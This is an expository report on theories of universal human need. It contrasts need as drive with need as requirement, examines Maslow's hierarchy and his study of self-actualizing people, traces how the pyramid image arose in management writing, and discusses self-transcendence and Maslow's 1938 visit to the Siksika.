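# Theories of universal human need, from Maslow to Doyal and Gough

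## What it means to say that people need something

A theory of universal human need describes what all people need, whatever their culture and whatever they want. Psychologists have used such theories to explain behaviour, development planners to decide what poor countries should provide first, and philosophers to work out what people owe one another. The best-known example is the ordered list of motives that the American psychologist Abraham Maslow published in 1943. In the influential *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), the philosopher Len Doyal and the social-policy scholar Ian Gough argue for two basic needs, physical health and autonomy (roughly, the ability to make informed choices).

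Maslow used "need" to mean what pushes people to act, while Doyal and Gough used it to mean what people must have to avoid serious harm. Some of the disputes over need theories come from shifting between these two meanings.

### The goal behind a need

Many statements of need leave out the goal. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for, and the answer might be to avoid sunburn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, which uses this example, gives the full form as "A needs X in order to Y", where A is whoever has the need, X is what would meet it, and Y is the goal. Any reason to meet such a need comes from the goal. A burglar may need a crowbar in order to force a door, but that gives nobody a reason to hand one over, and the burglar no longer needs it after giving up burglary.

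With other statements, such as "the baby needs its diaper changed", the question "what for?" sounds odd. The political philosopher Brian Barry, writing in 1965, thought that these statements still assume a goal, such as the baby's health, which the context supplies, and that the only interesting questions are about the goals. David Wiggins replied that "need" also has a categorical sense, in which a person needs something if they cannot avoid harm without it. Avoiding harm is then part of what the word means, rather than a goal that a person might or might not have.

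McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, define an absolute need as one that the needy being does not have the power to give up. A hunger striker can refuse food but still needs it. The burglar's need for a crowbar fails this test, as does a murderer's need for a weapon, which is their own example. They also use a linguistic test to distinguish a person's needs from requirements imposed from outside. If a king has ordered Tom's execution, one can say that Tom needs to be executed, but not that Tom *has a need* to be executed, because the requirement comes from the king's order and has nothing to do with Tom's good.

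Strictly, "goal" is the wrong word for Y in these cases. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, points out that a plant needs sunlight but has no goals. A newborn baby needs food before it can aim at anything. In both cases, Y is the condition of being alive and undamaged, which matters to how the organism fares whether or not the organism has ever considered it.

In *Needing and Necessity*, Fletcher does not accept that "need" has two senses. Fletcher compares "Hillary needs water" with "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" and finds nothing like the ambiguity of "bank". On Fletcher's account, "needs" works like "must". It means that something holds in every possibility that meets some standard, and only the standard changes from one sentence to the next. The standard is the election rules for the delegates, logic for "triangles need three sides", and morality for "a wrongdoer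 needs to be punished". Fletcher concludes that if the special needs are the things a person must have to avoid harm, then harm is the more basic idea, and need cannot be the foundation of ethics that some of its champions want. McLeod and colleagues instead explain harm in terms of need.

The dispute over whether harm explains need or need explains harm matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rebuild moral philosophy around needs. It matters much less to someone drawing up a list of needs, because either way that person must say what counts as damage to a human being and show that going without each item causes it.

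### Drives and requirements

Doyal and Gough address the ambiguity in their third chapter, "The Grammar of 'Need'". In *Conceptualising Human Needs and Wellbeing*, Gasper (2007) quotes their two definitions. In the first, a need is "a drive or some inner state that initiates a drive", a tension that builds up in an organism because it lacks something. This report calls a motive of this kind, which pushes a person to act, *need as a drive*. In the second, needs are "a particular category of goals which are believed to be universalisable", because people who do not achieve them suffer serious harm. This report calls something a person must have to avoid such harm, whether or not the person wants it, *need as a requirement*. Maslow used the word in the drive sense. In his 1943 paper (included in LibreTexts' *Required Reading*), he writes "need or drive" as though the terms were interchangeable.

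The urge to have something and the danger of going without it often occur together. An underfed person is hungry, and eating removes both the hunger and the danger. But either can occur without the other.

People can need something without feeling any urge for it. A person with untreated type 1 diabetes will die without insulin but has no urge for it. The patient feels thirsty instead, because the body is losing water along with the sugar it cannot use. Similarly, a child who gets too little vitamin D may develop rickets, as McLeod notes, but does not crave the vitamin.

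People can also crave things they do not require, as a smoker craves a cigarette. The misery of withdrawal does not seem to explain craving in general. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, observe that people addicted to alcohol or heroin often relapse long after withdrawal is over, and that cocaine's fairly mild withdrawal symptoms do not make it less addictive. Addicts need not even like the drug or expect to enjoy it, so a craving can persist when there is neither a harm to avoid nor a pleasure to gain. However, Harry Frankfurt, whose 1984 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, held that people who cannot get rid of a desire do suffer harm when others deny them its object. He gave such needs some of the moral weight he gave to a sick person's need for medicine. If Frankfurt is right, a strong and stubborn enough drive can create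 a requirement, but the requirement would be for relief, which treatment might provide as well as the drug or better.

McLeod denies that anyone ever feels a need. A walker feels thirst and infers from it that a drink is needed. The inference is usually sound, but it is wrong if the thirst is a side effect of a medicine, and dangerously wrong if the walker has a stomach injury and must not drink. On this view, needs resemble illnesses in that people learn about them by reasoning from signs and symptoms or by taking someone else's word. Someone else, such as a doctor, may therefore know what a person needs better than that person does. This alarms critics of need theories because it seems to permit experts to overrule the people they serve. But anyone who accepts that a diabetic needs insulin will find it hard to deny that others may know a person's needs better.

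Specialists confuse the two senses too. Gasper recalls a workshop from a British research project on needs and wants in the mid-1990s, attended by psychologists, economists, philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists. Most had been reading about needs for twenty years or more, yet they switched meanings almost from one sentence to the next. He thinks the switch is easy because a third use lies between the other two. This is the burglar's use, in which a need is whatever some objective requires, good or bad. It states a neutral fact, as talk of drives does, and it has the form "in order to", as talk of serious harm does. Suppose someone argues that people everywhere have a need for status, that they therefore need status to be content, and that society therefore ought to provide it. "Need" means first a drive, then a means to contentment, and finally a claim on other people, and none of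 these steps follows from the one before. Gasper suspects that the confusion comes from an over-rosy picture of human nature, in which evolution or Providence has given people only drives that do them good.

Confusing needs as drives with needs as requirements has had practical effects. In a 1989 survey of development economics, which Gasper quotes, the economist Nick Stern asked in what sense needs could be basic if people who could afford to meet them chose not to. This is a serious objection to a theory of drives, since a powerful drive should affect what people buy. It is much weaker against a theory of requirements, because people who can afford a decent diet but eat badly still need the nutrients they are missing. Their choices might be evidence that the planners had set the standard too high, but would not be enough to prove it.

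### Universal needs, wants and preferences

A *universal need* is a requirement that every human being has, whatever their culture or aims, such as food or sleep. Many genuine requirements are not universal, such as a patient's need for kidney dialysis. Theories of universal need can usually accommodate such cases by describing the need more generally. The dialysis patient needs health, as everyone does, but requires something most people do not in order to meet that need. Theorists can handle cultural differences in the same way. A Bedouin herder may claim to need camels and a New Yorker to need fast internet access, and a theorist can treat both as *satisfiers*, the particular goods, activities, relationships or institutions through which people in different places meet needs they have in common. However, a need described generally enough to fit everybody, such as "sufficient health", gives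 little guidance until someone specifies what it requires in a particular place.

In *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, Gough (2014) contrasts needs with *wants*, which he defines roughly as goals that come from a person's own tastes and surroundings. A *preference* is a want ranked against other options, and economists commonly infer it from what people choose. Gough, citing the philosopher Henry Shue, objects that this approach treats a gourmet's wish for more seasoning and a starving child's wish for water as simply preferences, which differ only in how much somebody will pay. This report later considers whether needs have a stronger claim than wants.

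Most people want most of what they need. But wanting something depends on my state of mind, while needing it does not, and I can be wrong about what I need. Something might also be good for a person who neither needs nor wants it, and *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction* (Fardell, 2022) gives the example of an improving but rather dull book.

### Needs and theories of well-being

If needs matter because people come to harm without them, the next question is what harm is, and so what makes a life go well. Philosophers commonly sort the answers into three groups, following a list Derek Parfit gave in 1984. Hedonists hold that well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants, and many count only the desires one would have if well informed. *Objective list* theorists hold that certain things, typically including health, knowledge and friendship,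 are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

Smoking shows how these theories differ. For a hedonist, a cigarette does some good if the smoker enjoys it, though that good must be weighed against the illness that may follow. On the simplest desire theory, it does some good even if the smoker doesn't enjoy it, because it fulfils a desire. On an objective list theory that includes health, the damage to the smoker's lungs is bad in itself, whatever the smoker feels about it.

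A list of needs looks like an objective list, and Gasper classifies it as one. This fits Doyal and Gough reasonably well. They count people as seriously harmed when something cripples their ability to pursue their own idea of a good life, and they insist that this is different from feeling anxious or unhappy, so a cheerful person can be badly harmed in their sense. But their definition lets each individual decide what a good life is, so it also allows a more modest reading, in which needs are what anyone must have to live well by any standard. A hedonist can agree that people need food and sleep, because starving and exhausted people enjoy very little. The economist Peter Penz, whose work influenced Doyal and Gough, defended basic needs on similar grounds, arguing that people with quite different political principles could all support them.

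The two readings lead to different conclusions in hard cases. People could be healthy and content without ever having been allowed to make an important decision. If autonomy is on the list only as a means to happiness, these people seem to lack nothing, and a hedonist might remove autonomy from the list. Someone who thinks autonomy is good in itself will say that they lack something they need. A theorist who wants everyone's agreement has reason to prefer the modest reading, but has to accept that people may disagree about cases like this one.

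Fardell proposes a third role for needs, in which a need theory describes how the things that make a life good fit together but leaves open what those things are. On this view, no quantity of other goods makes up for losing some parts of a person's life, such as a vocation or a particular relationship. These needs differ from one person to another, so they do not yield a universal list. The point about substitutes still applies to universal needs, since extra food does not make up for a lack of sleep.

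### What is true and what anyone ought to do about it

We can therefore ask whether any theory of need is true of people and whether it gives anybody a reason to act. The evidence that bears on the first question depends on what the theory means by "need". A theory of drives has to match what people pursue and in what order, while a theory of requirements has to match how people fare when they go without.

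Talk of need makes it easy to confuse facts about people with reasons to help them. If John has a migraine, the statement that he needs a painkiller seems both to describe a plain fact about him and to give a reason to provide one. McLeod and colleagues think it does both, because statements of absolute need describe facts that are themselves a source of reasons. But the general fact that human beings need something is not enough to create a reason to provide it. Everyone needs sleep, including someone who has just woken from a good night's rest, but nobody has a reason to offer that person a bed.

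People can agree on the facts about companionship and still disagree about who owes it to whom. Suppose research established beyond doubt that people without close relationships become ill and die early. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strangers owe help only in extreme need, where life or serious bodily harm is at stake, while love and moral support are for family, friends and others already connected to the person to provide. Kimberley Brownlee argued in 2020 that the need for social connection creates a general duty to associate with people who are deprived of it, where nobody else has a special responsibility to do so. The research would strengthen Brownlee's premise, and it might persuade some opponents that isolation counts as extreme need. It would not settle whether a lonely person's need obliges a stranger to spend time with them, how much time,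 or what the stranger may reasonably refuse to give up. If research instead showed that people fare perfectly well alone, Brownlee's argument would fail, because there would be no such need to meet.

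## Maslow's theory of needs as ordered motives

The most famous theory of need as a drive first appeared in a journal article, *A Theory of Human Motivation* (Maslow, 1943). Maslow sorted motives by their ultimate goals because he thought conscious desires were too varied and misleading to build a theory on. Someone who wants an ice cream may only want to cool their mouth, or may be looking for love without knowing it. Maslow relied mainly on clinical experience, complained that sound data were scarce, and offered the theory as a framework for future research. His book *Motivation and Personality* (1954) reprinted the article with additions, alongside a study of people he considered unusually healthy.

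Maslow was more cautious about universality than his reputation suggests. In the article, he claimed only that the basic needs are more widely shared than conscious desires, and he explicitly declined to claim that his list was final or held in every culture.

### The five sets of needs

The *physiological* needs include hunger, thirst, sex and sleep. Maslow declined to list them all because the number depends on how finely one describes them. The body regulates its water, salt, sugar, calcium and much else, and each could count as a need. He also thought hunger was a poor model for other motives, because it has an identifiable source in the body and is fairly independent of the rest of a person's life.

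The *safety* needs are for protection from danger and for an orderly, predictable world. Maslow thought they were easiest to see in children, who like routine and may panic when their parents quarrel. Healthy adults in peaceful societies show them only faintly, in a preference for secure jobs, savings accounts and insurance. They become dominant in wars, epidemics and crime waves, and in some neuroses.

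The *love* needs are for friends, a partner, children and a place in a group, and they include giving affection as well as receiving it. Maslow believed that unmet love needs were the most common cause of maladjustment in his society.

Maslow divides the *esteem* needs into the desire for strength, achievement, confidence and independence, and the desire for recognition from others. In a footnote, he admits that he does not know whether the desire for independence and freedom is universal. He is confident that people who have known real freedom would not willingly give it up, but he is unsure whether people born into slavery would feel the lack of it.

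*Self-actualization*, a term Maslow took from Kurt Goldstein, is the desire "to become everything that one is capable of becoming". One person might pursue it by being an ideal mother, another through sport, painting or invention. Maslow ranked it as the highest motive until late in his life, when he placed self-transcendence above it.

Maslow also described some motives that he did not place among the five. He tentatively proposed desires to know and to understand, noting that people sometimes pursue facts at great risk to their safety. He had evidence of these desires only in intelligent people, and thought they might depend on intelligence. In the 1954 book, he added aesthetic needs because some people seemed to sicken in ugly surroundings and recover in beautiful ones. Finally, he named conditions without which people can hardly satisfy their basic needs, such as freedom of speech, freedom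 of inquiry, justice and honesty. He did not regard these as ends in themselves, but thought people defend them almost as if they were.

### Prepotency

Maslow arranged the five sets of needs in an order of *prepotency*, from physiological needs up to self-actualization. He meant that someone who lacks several things will want the most basic of them most, and that if the lack is severe, it will take over the person's whole mind. An extremely hungry man, for example, dreams about food, remembers food and imagines utopia as a place with plenty to eat. Maslow also meant that once people have largely satisfied a need, it stops motivating them and the next one in the order starts to.

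Either claim could be true without the other. Starving people might think of nothing but food even if well-fed people showed no tendency to seek safety first, then love, then esteem. Studies of starvation are therefore mostly evidence about the deprivation claim. Maslow warned against generalising from emergencies. He thought psychologists were prone to this mistake because so many of them studied rats.

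Maslow's claim about gratification also shows how firmly he used "need" to mean a drive. He writes that a satisfied need should be treated as not existing, so a perfectly healthy and fortunate man has no need for food, safety or love except in passing moments of threat. This is reasonable as a statement about what is motivating the man, but it is false if a need is a requirement, since he would still come to harm if his food ran out.

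Maslow thought that a need could appear before the previous one was completely satisfied. To illustrate, he supposed that the average citizen was 85 per cent satisfied in physiological needs, 70 per cent in safety, 50 per cent in love, 40 per cent in self-esteem and 10 per cent in self-actualization. He called these figures arbitrary. He used another set to show that a need emerges gradually. When need A is only 10 per cent satisfied, need B may not be visible. When A is 25 per cent satisfied, B may have emerged by 5 per cent, and when A is 75 per cent satisfied, by 90 per cent.

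Combining the two sets of figures shows how gradual the order is. If emergence rises in a straight line between Maslow's last two points (he does not say that it does), the average citizen, whose need for love is half satisfied, would feel the need for esteem at a little under half strength and the need for self-actualization at about 30 per cent. All five sets of needs would motivate the same person at once. Maslow accepted this, and thought that a single act, such as making love, could serve several needs or even all of them.

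This makes the theory more believable, but also harder to test. If all the needs partly motivate everyone, a poor man who seeks respect does not refute the order. Maslow qualifies the theory further by saying that it concerns what people want, which they may not act on. He also says that the basic needs are more often unconscious than conscious, so a researcher checking the order could not simply trust either what people do or what they say they want.

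### The exceptions Maslow allowed

Maslow said that most of the people he had worked with seemed to have these needs in roughly this order, and then gave seven kinds of exception. Besides the gap between wanting and acting, they are:

- people who seem to put self-esteem before love
- innately creative people, who create even when their basic needs are unmet
- people whose aspirations hardship has permanently lowered, such as someone who after long unemployment is content with enough to eat
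- "psychopathic personalities", who in his view had been starved of love as infants and had lost the desire for it
- people who have never gone without something and so undervalue it
- people who give up everything for an ideal

Some apparent exceptions to Maslow's order of needs are consistent with it. Maslow thought that most people who put self-esteem before love are seeking love, because they believe that powerful people are the ones who get it. In other cases, a person undervalues a need only temporarily. A man who gives up his job to keep his self-respect may, after starving for six months, take the job back even if it means losing that self-respect.

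The creative person and the martyr are more serious problems for the deprivation claim, because both follow a higher motive while a lower need goes unmet. Maslow explained martyrs by arguing that people whose needs were well satisfied early in life, especially in the first two years, develop a character that can withstand deprivation later. This may be true, but then a person's present deprivations are not enough to predict what that person will want most. He also thought that people could get used to going without, and left it to later research to determine how much each process contributed.

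The person with lowered aspirations is a problem for the gratification claim, because he gets enough food but no higher need emerges. His case matters for need theories generally because how well off he is depends on whether needs are understood as drives or as requirements. He is doing well by the standard of drives, since he has all he wants, but he may still be badly off in terms of what he requires, and the fact that he has stopped wanting more may be part of the damage.

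### Deficiency and growth

In the 1950s, Maslow began to separate *deficiency needs*, the four lower sets, from *growth needs*. Compton (2018), in *Self-Actualization Myths*, quotes Maslow's remark that the rewards that satisfy deficiency needs "come from outside the person, not from within". Food, protection, affection and respect all depend on the world or on other people. The main growth need is self-actualization, which a person satisfies by using and developing their own capacities.

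The two kinds also respond differently to satisfaction. Eating reduces hunger, but Maslow thought growth tends to increase the desire for more growth, as when a violinist who improves wants to play better still. He had already noticed something similar about curiosity in the article, since people who learn one thing usually want to learn more. So the rule that a satisfied need stops motivating applies, at best, to the lower four sets.

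### The study of self-actualizing people

In 1943, Maslow wrote that little was known about self-actualization, because people who had satisfied their other needs were rare. In *Motivation and Personality*, he tried to learn more by studying people who seemed to have achieved it. The project grew out of his admiration for two of his mentors, the psychologist Max Wertheimer and the anthropologist Ruth Benedict, and his wish to understand what made them so unlike other people.

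Maslow looked for subjects among his acquaintances, public figures and historical figures. They had to be free of neurosis and other serious psychological disorders and making full use of their talents. Screening about 3,000 college students produced only one usable subject and a dozen or two who might become usable later. The historical figures he settled on included Thomas Jefferson and Abraham Lincoln in his last years. He considered others highly probable, including Albert Einstein, Eleanor Roosevelt, Jane Addams, William James and Spinoza. Many of the living subjects became self-conscious when they learned what he was studying, so he often had to rely on impressions gathered indirectly.

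Maslow repeatedly refined his idea of the self-actualizing person. He started with the everyday notion of a psychologically healthy person, studied people who fitted it, revised the definition to match his findings, and then dropped anyone who no longer fitted. He came to describe self-actualizing people as those who see reality clearly, accept themselves and others, care about problems outside themselves, enjoy privacy, treat people democratically, have an unhostile sense of humour and resist the pressures of their culture.

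Maslow's iterative procedure can correct mistakes. He gave up the popular idea that healthy people have no faults, and reported that his subjects could be stubborn, absent-minded and sometimes ruthless. But the procedure could not show whether he had started with the wrong people. A researcher who admired piety, obedience or military courage could have used it with different exemplars and found that the healthiest people were pious, obedient or brave. Napoleon made fuller use of his talents than most people, yet he is not in the sample. Maslow had no comparison group and no second judge choosing independently, and because he did not name his living subjects, nobody else could check his impressions of them. He admitted that the study did not meet ordinary scientific standards, but published it because he thought the question was too important to wait.

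This matters mainly because Maslow wanted to use the study to guide others, not just to describe people he admired. In a later essay on the psychology of health, he notes that earlier ages took the saint, the hero and the knight as ideals, and hopes that the self-fulfilling person may soon serve as "our guide and model". The values he used to choose the sample thus reappear as a finding about how people should live.

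### From being driven to being sick

The 1943 article already moves from what drives people to what is good for them. Near the end, Maslow proposes that anyone thwarted in a basic need "may fairly be envisaged simply as a sick man", just like someone who lacks vitamins. Nobody accuses a doctor of smuggling in values when the doctor diagnoses scurvy, and he sees no reason to treat a shortage of love differently. The reasoning has four premises:

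1. Thwarting a basic need makes people psychologically ill.
2. Such a condition is a sickness in the same sense as scurvy.
3. Sickness is bad for people, and health is good for them.
4. Healthy people are motivated mainly by the need to actualize themselves.

If all four are true, it is good for people to have their basic needs met, and self-actualization is part of a healthy life.

The first premise, that frustrating a basic need makes people ill, is a causal claim, and it is what makes a drive a requirement. Maslow's evidence for it is strongest for love, where he could cite clinical studies, but clinicians mostly meet unloved people who have become ill and seldom those who are coping. He had almost no evidence for self-actualization. His argument also risks circularity, because he treats illness as the sign that a frustrated desire was basic. If "basic" just means "makes people ill when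 thwarted", the first premise is true by definition, and the open question is which of the five sets of needs are basic.

Maslow had some reason to expect people's drives to match their requirements. He cited research by the psychologist P. T. Young suggesting that people tend to develop an appetite for whatever their bodies lack. But the match is imperfect even for nutrients, since a child can have rickets without craving vitamin D, and evidence about food does not establish that a craving for prestige signals a deficiency.

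The vitamin comparison in the second premise only partly succeeds. Doctors could recognise scurvy by its bleeding gums and unhealed wounds long before anyone knew about vitamin C, so they could find out independently what caused it. Maslow sometimes treats unmet needs as having comparable symptoms, such as feelings of helplessness. But he also says that anyone with an active, chronic need for love or esteem is unhealthy, which makes the wanting itself the illness. By that test, his man who has stopped wanting anything but food is not sick, though he is if the test is whether his needs have been thwarted.

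Maslow also does not say how badly a need must be thwarted before a person counts as sick. His average citizen gets only half the love and two-fifths of the esteem they need. If any shortfall counts as sickness, nearly everybody is sick, and we can no longer use the word to identify the people who most need help. Doctors can say roughly how little vitamin C leads to scurvy, and Maslow would need a similar threshold for love.

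The third premise is hard to deny for ordinary illness. The doctor treating scurvy relies on the value judgement that bleeding and early death are bad, but almost every patient shares it. Maslow could say the same about severe depression caused by isolation. It is less clear that a contented person with modest ambitions and unused talents is in a bad condition, and calling that person unhealthy assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

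The fourth premise is the weakest. Curing scurvy leaves patients free to live as they like, whereas Maslow's healthy person has a particular aim in life. It is also unclear which potentials a person ought to actualize. People can become good liars or torturers as well as good painters, and someone with a gift for both medicine and music may not have time to develop both. Maslow's examples are all admirable or harmless, but the idea of potential does not explain why harmful ones should be excluded.

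So the argument works best when applied to one need at a time. If researchers can show that lacking something causes a condition people have independent reasons to consider harmful, then it is a requirement, wherever Maslow ranked it. This is plausible for food, safety and love, less certain for esteem, and unsupported for self-actualization.

Maslow hedges the idea with "if I were permitted this usage", and the article's summary lists the problem of values, and the relation between needs and what is good for the organism, among the questions he had not dealt with. He nevertheless extends the idea to politics in a footnote, arguing that since only forces outside individuals can thwart their basic needs, sickness in individuals must ultimately come from sickness in society. This does not follow, because outside forces also include earthquakes and bereavement, which can leave a widow lonely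 even in a decent society. The footnote also defines a good society as one that allows people's "highest purposes to emerge" by satisfying their prepotent needs. This definition relies on the gratification claim. If people who are fed, safe, loved and respected do not go on to develop their capacities, a society could satisfy all those needs without bringing out their higher purposes.

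## How Maslow's theory became a pyramid, and the level he added later

Most people know Maslow's theory as a pyramid of five layers, with physiological needs at the base and self-actualization at the peak. Maslow does not seem to have drawn it. The pyramid came from people who taught and advised managers, and it spread a simpler version of his theory. It also leaves out another motive, which Maslow had placed above self-actualization by the time he died in 1970.

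### Who drew the pyramid

Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019), in *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, looked for the original drawing in Maslow's writings, including his papers in the archive at the University of Akron in Ohio, and found no trace of it. They also contacted people who might remember how he presented the theory. Those people assumed that the pyramid was his but could not recall him using it. Maslow might still have sketched one on a blackboard, but there is no pyramid in the 1943 article or *Motivation and Personality*, the works that writers usually cite for it. According to Sosteric (2026), in *Eupsychian Theory I*, the closest he came to a geometric image was a comparison with nested boxes, which he used to warn against simply listing needs.

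Douglas McGregor, a management theorist, did the most to bring Maslow's ideas to business. In a 1957 address at MIT, he credited Maslow and warned that he was himself overgeneralizing and ignoring important qualifications. Maslow read the address and told McGregor he had done "a very fine job". *Management Review* then printed an article based on the address, which went to all 30,000 members of the American Management Association. The article left out the warning and did not mention Maslow.

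In *The Human Side of Enterprise* (1960), McGregor wrote that once people have satisfied their lower needs, those needs "exist no longer" for practical purposes. Bridgman and colleagues treat this as McGregor's view and not Maslow's. That is unfair to McGregor, since Maslow's own article says that a satisfied need should be treated as not existing. But McGregor left out Maslow's point that most people have only partly satisfied each need, so several needs stay active at once. He also renamed love as "social" needs, which suited managers because an employer can offer company at work much more easily than love.

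Keith Davis, who later became president of the Academy of Management, drew the theory in his textbook *Human Relations in Business* (1957). The drawing, which Bridgman and colleagues reproduce, is a staircase of five steps that together form a right-angled triangle, with an executive in business clothes and a flag at the top. Sosteric calls it steps and Seattle Anxiety's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* calls it a triangular shape, and both are partly right.

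The earliest true pyramid that Bridgman and colleagues found is in "How Money Motivates Men", which the consulting psychologist Charles McDermid published in *Business Horizons* in 1960. McDermid advised managers to use the theory to assess their employees' needs and adjust their pay packages, aiming for "maximum motivation at lowest cost". He did not cite Davis, but both men called the top level "self-realization", whereas Maslow called it "self-actualization" and McGregor "self-fulfillment". Bridgman and colleagues infer that McDermid was working from Davis's staircase. He probably was, though other psychologists, such as Karen Horney, also used the term "self-realization".

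Many writers pictured the theory as a ladder until the 1980s, when a new generation of management textbooks made the pyramid standard. Maslow lived for ten years after McDermid's article and did little to correct it. Bridgman and colleagues suggest that he felt neglected by other psychologists, worried about money, and welcomed the attention and fees that business offered. He had no objection to Davis, whose summary table he found very convenient and expanded in his late essay "Theory Z" (*Z teorija* in the Lithuanian translation).

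### What the drawing changed

Maslow thought that needs emerge gradually, and he called it a "false impression" that people must fully satisfy one need before the next emerges. Someone who knows only the pyramid drawing could easily get that impression, because builders finish one layer of a pyramid before they start the next.

The lines between the layers also lead people to ask which level someone is on. Some management teachers and textbooks suggest that a skilled manager should know this about each employee. Maslow would have said that most people are on several levels at once, so the question has no answer for them. Bridgman and colleagues think a ladder would be a better image, because a climber's hands and feet are on several rungs at once and the climber can go down as well as up. The ladder is an improvement, but a climber eventually leaves the bottom rungs behind, whereas Maslow's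 average citizen still has some unmet need at every level.

The pyramid's narrow top suggests that few people reach self-actualization. This is closer to what Maslow believed, since he had screened college students and found almost no self-actualizing people. His made-up satisfaction figures for the average citizen fall with each higher need, so they would form a rough pyramid if drawn as bars. But that pyramid would show one person's five partly satisfied needs, not a population sorted into ranks.

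Readers in business were used to seeing companies drawn as pyramids, with executives at the top, and could easily confuse that pyramid with the pyramid of needs. Chris Argyris, a former student of McGregor's, wrote in 1964 that rewards connected with self-actualization existed mainly for senior managers, researchers, and some engineers and salespeople. That may have been true of the rewards, but other employees could still have had the need. In a 1958 lecture that Bridgman and colleagues quote, Maslow said an excellent soup was more creative than a mediocre painting, and he thought that raising children or making a home could be creative too. But he was not an egalitarian, and the "Theory Z" essay describes self-actualizing people as really superior to others.

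### Self-transcendence

*Self-transcendence* is the motive to serve or unite with something beyond oneself. In *Rediscovering the Later Version of Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs*, Koltko-Rivera (2006) points out that Maslow amended his theory in 1969 to put this motive a step above self-actualization.

In "Theory Z", Maslow divides self-actualizing people into two groups. The first are healthy, practical people who use their abilities well and get things done in the world as it is. He gives Eleanor Roosevelt as an example, and says Presidents Truman and Eisenhower probably belong with her. He calls the second group transcenders, and names Aldous Huxley and, less confidently, Albert Schweitzer, Martin Buber and Albert Einstein. The title follows McGregor's Theory X, which holds that workers need close control, and Theory Y, which holds that they can direct themselves.

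Transcenders have had moments of ecstasy and insight, which Maslow called peak experiences, or calmer, more contemplative "plateau" experiences, and they value these above anything else. Truth, beauty and goodness are their main motives. According to the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, Maslow found that when he asked such people why they did their work, they often named values like these and had no further reason to give. They also see their talents as temporarily in their care. They might demand a job because they were the best person for it, but would be just as ready to give it up to a better candidate.

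Self-actualization and self-transcendence differ in what a person aims for. Big Think illustrates this with Maslow's example of the ideal mother. A mother motivated by self-actualization may sincerely care about her child, but she is self-actualizing because she wants to become as good a mother as she can be. A mother motivated by self-transcendence would want the child to flourish even if someone else did the job better.

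Self-actualization and self-transcendence are hard to separate in practice. Maslow had already described self-actualizing people as caring about problems outside themselves. In "Theory Z" he admits that his theory cannot be exact at this level, because many people who are not self-actualizing, including some who are psychologically unhealthy, have transcendent experiences too. This counts against the idea that people reach self-transcendence only after self-actualization. He also says repeatedly that he is reporting impressions and has no data.

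Few students ever heard about the amendment. Compton cites a survey of 33 introductory psychology textbooks in which 82 per cent mentioned self-actualization, but self-transcendence never became nearly as familiar. Timing is probably part of the reason. Maslow published the change in the new *Journal of Transpersonal Psychology*, which few textbook writers are likely to have read, and he died the next year. The textbooks relied on his earlier works, and their pyramid already had self-actualization at the top. Many psychologists were also wary of anything that sounded religious. Buckler (2025), in *Maslow's greatest critic was... Maslow*, criticises educational psychologists for still emphasising the hierarchy over Maslow's later work.

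Koltko-Rivera wants to restore self-transcendence partly because the five-level version misrepresents what Maslow finally believed. Restoring it might also help psychologists understand altruism, wisdom, religious violence and people's views about the meaning of life, and develop theories that suit more cultures. The point about accuracy is convincing, but it concerns only what Maslow thought. It gives no reason to accept a sixth need to anyone who doubts that people have the first five in his order.

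### A need for something other than one's own good

Self-transcendence is much easier to add to a list of motives than to a list of what is good for people. Someone devoted to ending malaria, for example, wants fewer people to die of it and may want nothing for themselves.

The list could include having a cause to serve. This might well be good for the volunteer, whose life could feel empty without one, but she wants the cause to succeed. If colleagues falsely convinced her that malaria had disappeared, she would have had her cause and her satisfaction, but would still be horrified to learn the truth. The list could instead include the success of the cause, but then it would no longer be just a list of what is good for her, since the main beneficiaries are the people who would have caught malaria. Whether others should help her would depend on whether the cause was a good one, because people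 can be devoted to something beyond themselves and do terrible harm, as religious violence shows.

Self-transcendence can also conflict with everything else on the list. Martyrs give up their safety and often their lives. Maslow had the impression that even transcenders who made no such sacrifices were less happy than other self-actualizing people. He thought any of them could write a practical recipe for peace and brotherhood in five minutes, and that it saddened them that nobody followed it. Someone who tried to help these people by promoting only their own health, comfort and happiness could easily get in their way. It seems better to limit the list to things that benefit the person, and to accept that people may reasonably give some of them up for something else. Self-transcendence would then be a reason to let people make such sacrifices rather than another benefit to provide.

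### What Maslow owed to the Siksika

In the summer of 1938, Maslow spent about six weeks with the Siksika, a Blackfoot people whose reserve is in southern Alberta. Some writers now say he took his theory from them.

The visit itself is well documented. Lawrence (2025) reports in *Blackfoot Education* that Maslow travelled with the psychologist Lucien Hanks and the anthropologist Jane Richardson, and they carried a letter of introduction from Ruth Benedict. The elders wanted the visitors to record their ceremonies for later generations. Hanks and Richardson changed their plans to do so, but Maslow continued his own research on dominance and sexual behaviour. For *Reconsidering Maslow and the hierarchy of needs from a First Nations' perspective*, Bear Chief, Choate and Lindstrom (2022) interviewed Siksika elders, who said the community found his questions to women intrusive and merely tolerated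 him.

Maslow was deeply impressed. In an unpublished manuscript from 1939, he estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of the Blackfoot were more secure than the most secure 5 per cent of "our population". The estimate reflects what struck him, but it is poor evidence about the Siksika because he did not speak their language and relied partly on a test he had designed for his college students. In a later manuscript, written with John Honigmann, he conceded that he might have misinterpreted some behaviour.

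The claim that the hierarchy came from the Siksika is much more speculative. In TEDNA's *Maslow's hierarchy connected to Blackfoot beliefs*, the social work professor Cindy Blackstock says that Maslow was stuck on his theory before he visited the Siksika and that Blackfoot beliefs shaped it. Ravilochan, in *Maslow got it wrong*, wrote that Maslow had borrowed and misrepresented Siksika teachings, but a later version of the article in The Esperanza Project says only that their way of life may have inspired him. Another writer traced the pyramid to the shape of a Blackfoot tipi, which cannot be right if Maslow never drew a pyramid.

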